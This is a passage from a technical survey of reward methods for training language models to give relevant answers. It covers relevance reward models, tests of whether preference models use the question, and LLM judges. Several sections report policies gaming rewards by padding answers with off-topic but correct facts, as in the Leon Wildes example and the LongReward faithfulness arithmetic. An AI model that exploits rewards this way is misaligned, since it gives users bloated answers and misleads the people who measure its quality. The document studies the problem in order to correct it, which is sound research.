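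The relevance model was right about 69.6% of sub-sentences. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The model either rejected background that workers had accepted or accepted closely related background that they had marked as irrelevant. It rarely rejected a direct answer. For the question about first impressions, such a model would probably accept "be punctual" but might accept or reject a sentence explaining why punctuality impresses people.

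### Relevance against completeness

Relevance resembles precision, the share of an answer's content that the question requires, and completeness resembles recall, the share of the required content that the answer includes. Rewarding recall alone encourages padding. The search agents trained with the token recall reward padded their answers, and so did the policy trained without a relevance reward. With all three rewards, relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose.

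Changing only the weight on relevance moves the policy along this trade-off. These are results on the test questions:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

One test question asks when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. With the weight at 0.4, the answer covers the secret shipments of 1775, the treaty of 1778, and later help from Spain and the Dutch Republic. At 0.3 it adds that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and at 0.2 it also names the two treaties that led to the declaration. Someone who wanted a date would prefer the answer at 0.4, and a student might prefer the one at 0.2.

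Relevance and completeness don't have to conflict, since an answer can become more complete by adding only relevant points. Part of the conflict comes from how Wu and colleagues measured completeness. They trained their completeness model by comparing the passage sentences an answer drew on with those behind a worker's corrected version, and a policy that copies passages will cover many of the latter. This measure also requires a finite list of what belongs in the answer. The ASQA questions have such a list because each reading of the question has a definite answer, but there is none for first impressions.

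### Later uses of the same reward models

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same data to train policies without reinforcement learning. Its method adds the difference in relevance between the two answers in each pair to DPO's training objective. It gave better combinations of relevance and general preference than reinforcement learning, and took 9.4 GPU hours per model instead of 34. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning becomes noisier when a relevance reward that jumps between +1 and −1 is added to a continuous preference score.

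Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, wanted users to be able to choose the balance after training. Their method trains several models on different mixtures of the rewards and then averages the models' parameters. Suppose one model trained on 80% relevance and 20% completeness, and another on the reverse. For a user who wants 65% relevance, the program solves

$$0.8\lambda + 0.2(1-\lambda) = 0.65$$

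and gets $\lambda = 0.75$, so the merged model takes three quarters of its parameter values from the first model and one quarter from the second. An older method, Rewarded Soups, trains each model on a single reward instead.

Repeating this for many balances produces a trade-off curve. Xie and colleagues measured the area that each curve encloses, which is larger when a policy can score well on both rewards. The area rose from 0.82 with Rewarded Soups to 0.86 for completeness and relevance, and from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality and relevance. Improving one quality in the merged models still lowered the other, but by less.

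*Merge and Guide* (2025) uses the same three reward models. None of this is much evidence about relevance as people see it. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues ran a human evaluation, and both plotted their curves using scores from the reward models, including the one that misjudges about 30% of sub-sentences. Xie and colleagues added some grading by GPT-4, which also favored their method.

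### Letting AI models do the marking

Marking an answer took about six minutes and cost about $1.65, so marking all 3,353 answers would cost about $5,500. This was not expensive compared with the alternatives, since comparing four whole answers took just as long and writing a reference answer took 15 minutes. But the expense recurs for other models, because the reward models were trained on T5-large's mistakes. Wu and colleagues chose not to use them on ChatGPT's answers because they feared the reward models wouldn't generalize.

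Newer work often uses a language model as the annotator. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to write long reports one paragraph at a time. At each point the policy writes eight candidate paragraphs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on relevance to the query, fit with the outline, and coherence with the text so far, and the average of the three scores is the reward. GRPO compares the eight candidates only with each other, so a digression in paragraph four doesn't reduce the credit for paragraph one.

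To test whether this separation mattered, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. On a benchmark of research reports, it scored 33.4 with one reward for the whole document, 34.2 with the paragraph scores added together, and 35.6 when each paragraph kept its own score. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding each paragraph separately rather than from the more detailed scoring. Human annotators also preferred the reports from paragraph-level training, which had an average rank of 1.84 out of 3, compared with 2.41 for whole-document training.

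Relevance was the most important of the three scores. Leaving it out lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's result from 38.8 to 35.0, while leaving out coherence or fit with the outline lowered it to 36.0 or 36.4. The untrained model scored 35.9, so removing any one score eliminated most or all of the benefit of training. In a separate test, splitting each document into more segments improved results up to six segments, but results fell with eight or ten.

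Other methods reward units smaller than a paragraph. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) scores every sentence on several aspects and trains on the scores with a form of DPO. *Text2Grad* (2025) converts written critiques into rewards for the phrases they mention, and this worked much better than giving every token a separate reward. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a similar advantage on an answer that repeats itself. A model that scored segments gave the repeated sentences low rewards, while a token-level model still rewarded parts of them.

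Another possibility is to judge the whole answer against several criteria and then work out which words each judgment concerns. Suppose B meets the criterion "gives usable advice" and fails "leaves out unrelated facts". If half of its group meets each criterion and both carry equal weight, B's advantage is +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. These sum to zero, so B contributes nothing to ordinary training. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two amounts separate. It adds one criterion at a time to the policy's prompt and measures how much the policy's next-token probabilities change at each position. Positions with larger changes get more of that criterion's credit. The penalty should then fall mainly on the carvings and the clock, and the positive credit on the advice. Across medical and science benchmarks, this improved on ordinary training with criteria by 4.2% on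 average.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model for the same job, using stretches of text that a language model has labelled. The model's "relevance" scores show which tokens bear on a criterion, so a token can score highly because it is off-topic.

### Deciding what counts as a digression

The original relevance label covers digression, repetition and incoherence. Incoherence made up only about 1% of the marks, but including repetition muddles the label, because a repeated piece of advice still addresses the question. A policy could raise this reward by repeating itself less while digressing as often as before.

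In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven fields mark five types of error, including irrelevance, in human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions from Reddit. In a human answer about why it is taboo to talk about wages, for example, an expert marked a passage urging readers to "discuss discuss discuss" as contributing nothing. Both human and GPT-4 answers scored high on relevance and low on completeness, and the researchers trained their error-detecting model only on missing information. These results suggest that a relevance reward may have less to correct in a policy as good as GPT-4 than it did in T5-large, though it could still be needed to stop a completeness reward from causing padding.

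Even with a separate label, people can disagree about which side remarks are welcome. When asked about the song "I'm Coming Out", ChatGPT named Diana Ross, the writers and the release date. The policy from Wu and colleagues added a 2003 cover by Amerie and a remix. The researchers consider such background necessary for ambiguous questions and criticize ChatGPT's answers for lacking it, but a reader who only wanted to know who sang the original could reasonably mark the cover and remix as irrelevant.

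In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), an annotator highlights passages they like or dislike and says why, and the model rewrites the disliked ones from left to right. Each rewrite forms a preference pair with the version before it, and training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary preferences between two answers. The explanations can show whether a passage was marked as a digression or a repetition, but they still reflect what one annotator wanted from the answer.

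## Do reward models trained on preferences take the question into account?

Marks on individual passages show where an answer digresses, but most reward models learn from less detailed feedback, in which a person or a language model picks the better of two answers to the same question. A model trained on many such choices can score new answers without a reference, so D doesn't lose reward merely for giving unusual advice. But the model may learn what good answers generally look like and give too little weight to the question.

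### Learning from pairs of answers

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by comparing them two at a time. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs in the dataset:

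$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose. If both answers have the same reward, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If its reward is lower by 1, the loss is 1.31.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a language model processes the question and the answer and outputs a score at the answer's final token. Developers discard its outputs at earlier tokens. When Nikulkov compared pairs of answers using the scores halfway through, seven ordinary reward models identified the better answer only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores partway through B are therefore a poor guide to where B starts to digress.

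### Why the loss can fall without the question

The question appears in the formula, but the loss can fall even if the reward doesn't depend on the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that different examples in a preference dataset typically contain different answers. A model can therefore widen the reward gap within each pair, which lowers the loss, by looking at the answers alone.

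Suppose annotators preferred answer A, which is about smiling, to answer C, which is about CVs, for the question about first impressions. The model could reduce its loss on this pair by learning either that A fits this question better or that advice about smiling is better than advice about CVs. The difference shows only when someone asks how to write a CV and a model that learned the second lesson still scores A higher. Adding the same two answers to the dataset with the CV question, and with C preferred, could prevent this. A reward that did not depend on the question would have the same gap between A's and C's scores in both cases, so its total loss would be lowest at a gap of zero, with a loss of 0.69 on each pair.

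Bradley–Terry training also leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the question, and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show in *Poolwise* (2026) that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, because the gaps between the scores stay the same. All the answers to one question could therefore score around 10 and all the answers to another around −3, whatever their quality. This makes no difference to GRPO, but it matters when developers use the scores to choose training data from many questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by keeping the top-scoring 30% of a mixed pool. Small models trained with Bradley–Terry kept answers that people had rated 3.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, while models trained to predict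 the ratings kept answers rated 3.22.

### Changing or removing the question

Mao and colleagues tested a released reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on answer pairs from two of its training datasets. They kept each pair but replaced its question with random others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' reward scores stayed centered on their original values.

A reward that measured only relevance should give both answers similarly low scores, since neither addresses the random question, and the gap should mostly disappear. But an ordinary reward model also measures qualities such as clarity, so it can still score the clearer of two irrelevant answers higher. Both answers in a typical preference pair are probably on topic, in which case other qualities would account for most of the gap even with the original question. The test shows that this model's gaps depend mainly on the answers,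 but it doesn't show that the model would fail to distinguish a relevant answer from an irrelevant one.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models' scores for solutions to mathematics problems changed when parts of the input were removed, including the entire problem. The study sampled 32 solutions per problem. Removing the problem generally changed the scores less than removing half of the solution's steps, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. These reward models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect, not on preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about Bradley–Terry models.

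Leaving out the problem also had little effect on the reward model's selection of solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 64.4% on four benchmarks without selection. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, the average was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it.

This probably happens because a worked solution repeats the problem's numbers and conditions, so removing the question loses little information. D doesn't restate its question, so removing it might matter much more for answers like D.

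Xu and colleagues also found that pairing solutions with different problems changed the scores more than removing the problem did. Replacing the numbers in the original problem changed them most, especially on school-level problems. A reward that ignored the problem could not have reacted to any of these changes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly check whether the whole input is consistent, without necessarily verifying the reasoning.

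### The question-swap test

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied a question-swap test to preference-trained models and to models trained on ratings. They used 1,038 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and scored each one again with several substitutes for its question:

- four other questions chosen at random
- the four most similar questions in the dataset
- three related tasks, written by a language model, that ask for something else
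- three paraphrases of the original question

The table shows how far the average score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores. The paraphrase column instead shows the average change in either direction.

| Reward model | Trained on | Random question | Similar question | Related task | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen) | Preferences | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
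| Skywork (Llama) | Preferences | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 | Preferences | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

All six models take the question into account. Replacing the question with a random one lowered scores by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations in five of them, enough to put a typical answer below almost every answer paired with its own question. Even Tulu 3, whose scores fell by only 1.1 standard deviations, scored 88% of answers higher with their own question than with any of the four random ones. Paraphrasing the question changed scores little, so they depend on the question's meaning and not just its wording.

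Some questions might produce higher scores for any answer, as the free constant $c(x)$ allows. To check this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same polite promise to do its best to help. The original question then scored higher than all four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance, so the large losses must come from the mismatch between question and answer. The comparison is less clean for the related tasks, because two models, DPA and the Llama version of Skywork, still tended to give the original question a higher score when the reply was fixed.

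The test is sensitive to formatting. Most of these models output the score at a special marker at the end of the answer. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker, the loss from a random question shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 for the Qwen version of Skywork and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. A developer who forgot the marker could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the question.

Training on preferences doesn't by itself make a model insensitive to the question, since the two Skywork models reacted about as strongly as the models trained on ratings. To compare the methods more directly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen models on the same pairs in different ways. These are the losses from random questions:

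| Training method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Bradley–Terry, using the size of the rating difference | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Predicting each answer's rating | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Predicting only whether the answer won | 0.71 | 1.95 |

Models reacted more strongly when they were trained on how much better one answer was, rather than only on which answer was better. The detail in the labels may matter more than whether training uses pairs. Training settings also account for some of the difference. The larger rating model's loss fell from 2.75 to 2.40 when it used the settings chosen for Bradley–Terry.

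### Score levels and score gaps

These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues because a wrong question can lower the scores of two answers without changing the gap between them. Suppose a reward model scores a short, apt answer (A) and a generic answer (E), each with two different questions. The scores are invented.

| Question | A | E | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I make a good first impression?" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
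| "How can I get better at the violin?" | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Both answers lose three points when the question changes, so the question clearly affects the model's scores. But A still outscores E by the same margin, which is the wrong order for the violin question. A violinist could get some use from E's advice to prepare well and learn from each attempt, but none from A's advice about greeting people.

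For GRPO, the gaps between rewards in a group matter more than their overall level. A reward model that passes the question-swap test should still be useful when one answer in a group is completely off topic. If C scores well with a question about CVs but two or three standard deviations lower with the one about first impressions, it will probably score far below A. But most answers sampled from a competent policy are at least roughly on topic, so the gaps between them are smaller and may depend mostly on style, length and other features of the answers themselves.

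Smaller mismatches are also harder to detect. Replacing the question with a related task lowered the models' scores by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, generally less than replacing it with a random question. The drops for related tasks also correspond better to accuracy on Focus, the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that concerns on-topic answers. The three models whose scores fell by more than 2 standard deviations got at least 94% on Focus, and the other three got 75% or less. ArmoRM, which had reacted most strongly to random questions, was in the lower group. With only six models, this pattern could be a coincidence.

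*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) tested even slighter digressions. It compared two long versions of the same answer, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted a little. For the question "Why are the Kardashians so famous?", the drifting version adds remarks about how social media blurs public and private life. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters scored the on-topic version higher in 50.0% of cases, and one with 2 billion did so in 39.8%. In the Kardashian example the drifting version is also longer, so length bias may have offset some of the penalty for drift. This combination is realistic, since B's digressions also make it longer.

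### Separating out the part that ignores the question

Mao and colleagues try to correct the problem during training. They split the reward into a prompt-related part, which depends on both the question and the answer, and a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Since Bradley–Terry training uses only gaps, they split the gap between two answers. If $\Delta r$ is the full gap, its prompt-free part $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

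$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) - \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The average weights each question by how likely it is to have produced the two answers. After subtracting the prompt-free part, the model should favor neither answer on average. The left side falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval, without a second reward model.

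Suppose three questions are equally likely and the gaps are 3, 2 and 1. The prompt-free gap is 2, because subtracting 2 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 and average 0.5. The prompt-related part is therefore 1 for the question with a gap of 3.

During training, the program calculates the prompt-free gap for each pair in a batch and updates the model only on pairs whose gap is small or negative. It returns the other pairs to the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. A large prompt-free gap means the model already favors the chosen answer whatever the question, and more training on that pair could strengthen this bias. A negative gap means the model is biased toward the rejected answer, so an update must either reduce that bias or make the model use the question better.

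Mao and colleagues first tried this on two datasets designed to mislead a 1-billion-parameter model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known winner. In one dataset, the preferred answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Accuracy was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with their method. In the other, they copied pairs, added a request for the shortest or longest possible response to the question, and reversed the preference to match. Adding these pairs lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 52.0% to 46.4%. Their method reached 51.6%, but largely by giving priority to the original pairs, so this isn't strong evidence that the model learned to follow the requests about length.

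On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 72% to 82%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 66% to 75%. It also raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.8% to 44.7% when reward models trained on another dataset selected the best of 32 answers.

These benchmarks measure overall preference, and relevance is only part of that. Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part of the reward as a score, though it looks like a natural relevance reward, because treating the reward as a simple sum of two parts may not split it accurately. Also, if two answers are so specific that only one question could have produced them, the whole reward gap between them counts as prompt-free under this definition, even if the model relied heavily on that question.

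### Adding answers to other questions

Tianqi Liu and colleagues change the training data instead to build their robust reward model (RRM). They add pairs in which one answer responds to the question and the other responds to a different question in the dataset, and they label the first as the winner. They also add pairs in which both answers respond to other questions, and they label these as ties.

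A reward model that ignores the question will get some of the added pairs wrong, because A has to score higher than C when the question is about first impressions and lower than C when it is about CVs. The ties address the result from Mao and colleagues more directly, since they train the gap toward zero when neither answer fits.

RRM outperformed ordinary training in both sets of experiments that used it for comparison. Mao and colleagues measured 77% on RewardBench for RRM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, halfway between the scores for ordinary training and their own method. Lu and colleagues found that RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 83.2% to 85.9%. They had to adapt RRM because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so for tied pairs they penalized the squared difference between the two rewards.

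RRM lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 81.0% in the Gemma experiment but raised it from 67% to 75% in the Llama experiment. The adaptation for ties or the different training data could explain the difference.

Answers to randomly chosen questions are easy negatives, and the question-swap results suggest that many reward models can already recognize them. Answers to closely related questions, or good answers with a digression added, might teach a model more about relevance. But they would be harder to label, because an answer to a related question is sometimes a good answer to the original one.

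### Reconstructing the question from the answer

Lu and colleagues' own method, CARP, measures how well an answer matches its question and uses the result in training. Like Ragas, it works back from the answer to the question, but it predicts the question's embedding instead of writing new questions. It does this in four steps:

1. Lu and colleagues collect 20,000 questions with four answers each, three of them written by different language models.
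2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text by a small number of active features, converts each answer into a list with at most 192 nonzero entries.
3. A linear decoder learns to predict the question's embedding from this list. Features that the four answers share probably reflect the question, while differences in style should average out.
4. The squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one becomes the answer's alignment score.

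If $u$ is the answer's list of features, $e_x$ the question's embedding, and $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{b}$ the decoder's learned parameters, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \lVert \hat{L}u + \hat{b} - e_x \rVert^2$$

The score is an error, so lower is better. For the question "Are tacos a Mexican food dish?", a plain answer scored 0.7713 and a gushing rewrite of it scored 0.7767. The difference is tiny, but across 300 answers the decoder gave the original a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The figure was 79.3% when the decoder's training data had only one answer per question.

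CARP adds the errors of the chosen answer, $s_c$, and the rejected answer, $s_r$, to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{CARP}} = -\log \sigma\big((r_c - r_r) + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

where $k$ sets the strength. Suppose $k$ times the error is 1.0 for the chosen answer and 1.5 for the rejected one. The second term is then −0.5, so the model needs a gap of 2.5 to reach the loss that a gap of 2 would give in ordinary training. When the chosen answer matches the question less well, a smaller gap is enough. If the model fits the data perfectly, the reward it learns is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error:

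$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,s(x,y)$$

CARP made both reward models more sensitive to drift. The 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%, and the 2-billion-parameter model did so in 56.4%, up from 39.8%. The larger model still scored the drifting version higher more than a third of the time. CARP also made the scores less dependent on length. When two versions of an answer differed mainly in length, the larger model's choices were split about 25 to 75 with ordinary training and 48 to 52 with CARP.

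Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the larger model and from 72.5% to 74.5% for the smaller one. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-corrected win rate rose slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected win rate didn't change.

The alignment score alone could not predict human preferences. The decoder gave the chosen answer a lower error than the rejected one in only 48.7% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the score adds information that the preference labels lack. The result could also mean that both answers in most pairs are about equally relevant, or that the decoder misses differences that people notice. D could be as difficult for the decoder as it is for Ragas. CARP still relies on the preference labels for factual accuracy.

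Refusals cause a more serious problem. When someone asks for help with something dangerous, annotators usually prefer a refusal, but a refusal contains little of what the question asked for, so its error is high. CARP lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one, even though Lu and colleagues switched off the extra term whenever the chosen answer's error exceeded the rejected answer's by more than 0.005, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. When they raised that threshold to 1.0, so that the term applied to almost every pair, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 65.7%. Whether a refusal counts as relevant therefore affects training in practice, and *WinSyn* and *EmbGen* disagree on this point.

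## What does an LLM judge reward when it scores relevance without a reference?

A reward model has to learn what a good answer looks like from preferences. An LLM judge, a general language model that grades answers, can instead follow a written definition of relevance. It doesn't need a reference either, so D's unusual advice about listening can get full marks. Language models have become much better at grading since 2023, but a judge's grade still tends to reflect more than relevance.

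### Grades, choices and counts

A judge can grade each answer on a scale (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two answers (pairwise judging). It can also count the share of relevant statements, as in *WinSyn*. An instruction for grading might read:

> Grade from 1 to 5 how directly the answer addresses the question. Ignore whether it is true, complete, long or well written. Accept any reasonable reading of the question. Give a 5 if every part of the answer addresses the question, a 3 if about half does, and a 1 if nothing does or the answer is a refusal. Give your reason in one sentence, then the grade.

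Unlike *WinSyn*, this instruction gives refusals the lowest grade, so safety needs a separate reward. The verdicts below on the five answers about first impressions are invented but plausible.

| Answer | Grade | Relevant statements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and apt | 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| B, apt but padded | 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| C, about CVs | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 |
| D, apt but unusual | 5 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
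| E, generic | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

Three of B's six statements are advice, and the other three are facts about carvings, clocks and eye colour. Removing the fact about clocks would raise the share of advice to 3/5, or 0.60. Adding a fourth piece of advice would raise it to 4/7, or 0.57, so a policy can improve its score almost as much by writing more advice as by cutting a digression.

C has three statements, all about CVs. A judge that interprets the question as being about meeting people will label none of them relevant. If it assumes the user is applying for a job, it might label all three relevant, which would raise C's score from 0 to 1.

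### Turning verdicts into advantages

GRPO can use the grades directly. Their mean is 3.2 and their standard deviation 1.6, so A and D each get an advantage of +1.13, B gets −0.13, E −0.75 and C −1.38. These values are sensible, but a competent policy seldom writes anything as irrelevant as C. If every answer in a group gets a 5, the policy learns nothing from that question. If three answers get a 4 and one gets a 5, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, even if the extra point was due to chance.

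OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train models with their own rewards, warns that training won't help a model that always gets the lowest or the highest score. The risk is greatest with yes/no verdicts. If each of eight answers passes independently with probability $p$, the probability that all eight get the same verdict is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

If answers pass or fail independently, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score is under 1% at a 50% pass rate but 66% at a 95% pass rate. A policy that almost always stays on topic would therefore learn nothing from about two thirds of its groups.

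Yes/no verdicts can still work when the standard is hard to meet. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a policy on a judge's yes/no verdicts, and 92.4% to 96.6% of the policy's writing counted as excellent, depending on the evaluation method. This policy generally did better than one trained with a reward model, even though the reward model's scores were finer-grained.

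Pairwise judging leaves fewer ties but takes more comparisons. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, reduces this to 16 by arranging the answers in a circle and comparing each one only with the next. A training step with 128 questions then takes 2,048 comparisons instead of 15,360.

For each pair, NVIDIA's judge outputs a helpfulness grade from 1 to 5 for both answers, $s_i$ and $s_j$, and a ranking $s_r$ from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the grades are equal, the ranking breaks the tie:

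$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If two answers both have a grade of 4 and their ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. The ranking scale has no middle value, so it breaks every tie. Each answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

Breaking every tie helps when judging overall quality but can harm relevance scoring. A and D address the question equally well, so a judge that has to choose between them must use something else, such as wording or length, and training then reinforces that preference. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, grades responsiveness one report at a time and uses pairwise comparison for reasoning and synthesis. *UniCreative* (2026) prefers pairwise comparison for creative writing because a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with.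 The two positions are compatible because relevance, unlike the quality of a story, has a natural maximum, reached when every part of an answer addresses the question.

### LongReward

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM judge, GLM-4, to train models that answer questions about long documents. GLM-4 graded each answer from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, logicality, faithfulness to the document and completeness, and the reward was the average of the four grades. Relevance was only part of the helpfulness grade, alongside meeting the user's needs, thoroughness and formatting.

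They sampled ten answers to each question and used DPO to train the policy on the best and worst. On long-document benchmarks graded by GPT-4o, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 55.0 to 59.9, and that of a GLM model with 9 billion rose from 56.6 to 62.1.

Two of the researchers then compared the Llama model's answers to 50 questions before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The trained model won 54% of the comparisons overall and lost 8%. On helpfulness it won only 14% and lost 2%, or seven questions to one. The gain in faithfulness was larger, with 32% won and 4% lost, so most of the improvement was probably not in relevance. Relevance did clearly improve in at least one case. When a user wanted a summary of one model's results on a benchmark, the Llama model added a lot of unrelated material before training and left it out afterward.

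The reward agreed with human preferences on 66.2% of 464 answer pairs. Removing the helpfulness grade lowered this to 63.1%, while removing either faithfulness or completeness lowered it to 57.8%.

Adding irrelevant statements to an answer can even raise the average. The faithfulness grade is ten times the share of statements that the document supports, with half credit for partial support. Suppose the document fully supports three of an answer's four statements, for a grade of 7.5. Adding four irrelevant facts copied from the document raises the grade to 8.75, because seven of eight statements now have support. If the other grades stay the same, the total reward rises by 0.31. The helpfulness grade would have to drop by 1.25 points to cancel that gain.

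### A separate term for relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into this problem when they rewarded correct facts. One of their early policies, asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. They added a term for relevance. If an answer makes $T$ claims and web searches support $F$ of them, its reward is

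$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

The first two terms reward accuracy and detail. For the third, the model that training started from acts as the judge. It generates its own answer to the question, $y_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy receives a reward of $\mu$ if the judge rates the policy's answer $y$ as better.

The weight $\mu$ has to be large enough to offset the reward for padding. Suppose one answer makes two correct claims and another adds 30 correct facts about immigration law. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1, the short answer scores 0.78 without the third term and the padded one scores 1.32. The judge can reverse this order only if $\mu$ is greater than 0.54 and it rates the short answer, but not the padded one, above its own.

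With the full reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average across six benchmarks, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. A judge also preferred the new answers to the starting model's more than half the time, so the extra facts didn't make them less helpful overall. But the judge compares general quality as well as relevance. The comparison can protect against answers like the one about immigration law, but an answer that goes slightly off topic could still earn $\mu$ by being better in other ways.

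### Judges trained to reason

Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4 without further training. Since 2025, many researchers have trained their judges, often to write out reasoning before giving a verdict. *J1* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning. Its judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers, and check their first assessments. The judges outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks with no verifiable answer, but not on verifiable ones.

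LLM judges are usually trained to assess overall quality. The prompt in *JudgeLRM* (2025) combines helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail in one score from 1 to 10. NVIDIA trained its judge by penalizing differences between the judge's grades and human grades. Some of the training data came from HelpSteer3, whose raters don't rate relevance separately. A high score from such a judge may mean that an answer is relevant, or that it is accurate and detailed enough to make up for a digression.

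Reward models sometimes outperform untrained judges. *LitBench* (2025) collected pairs of stories from Reddit and found that small reward models trained on such pairs were more accurate than the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison also depends on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), ordinary reward models were better than judges that write out their assessment at 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, the reward models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while the judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

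Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes about stories. It predicted 79% of the votes correctly, and they treated its verdicts as the standard. They then trained smaller judges to predict those verdicts. Half of these smaller judges reasoned before answering, and the rest answered directly.

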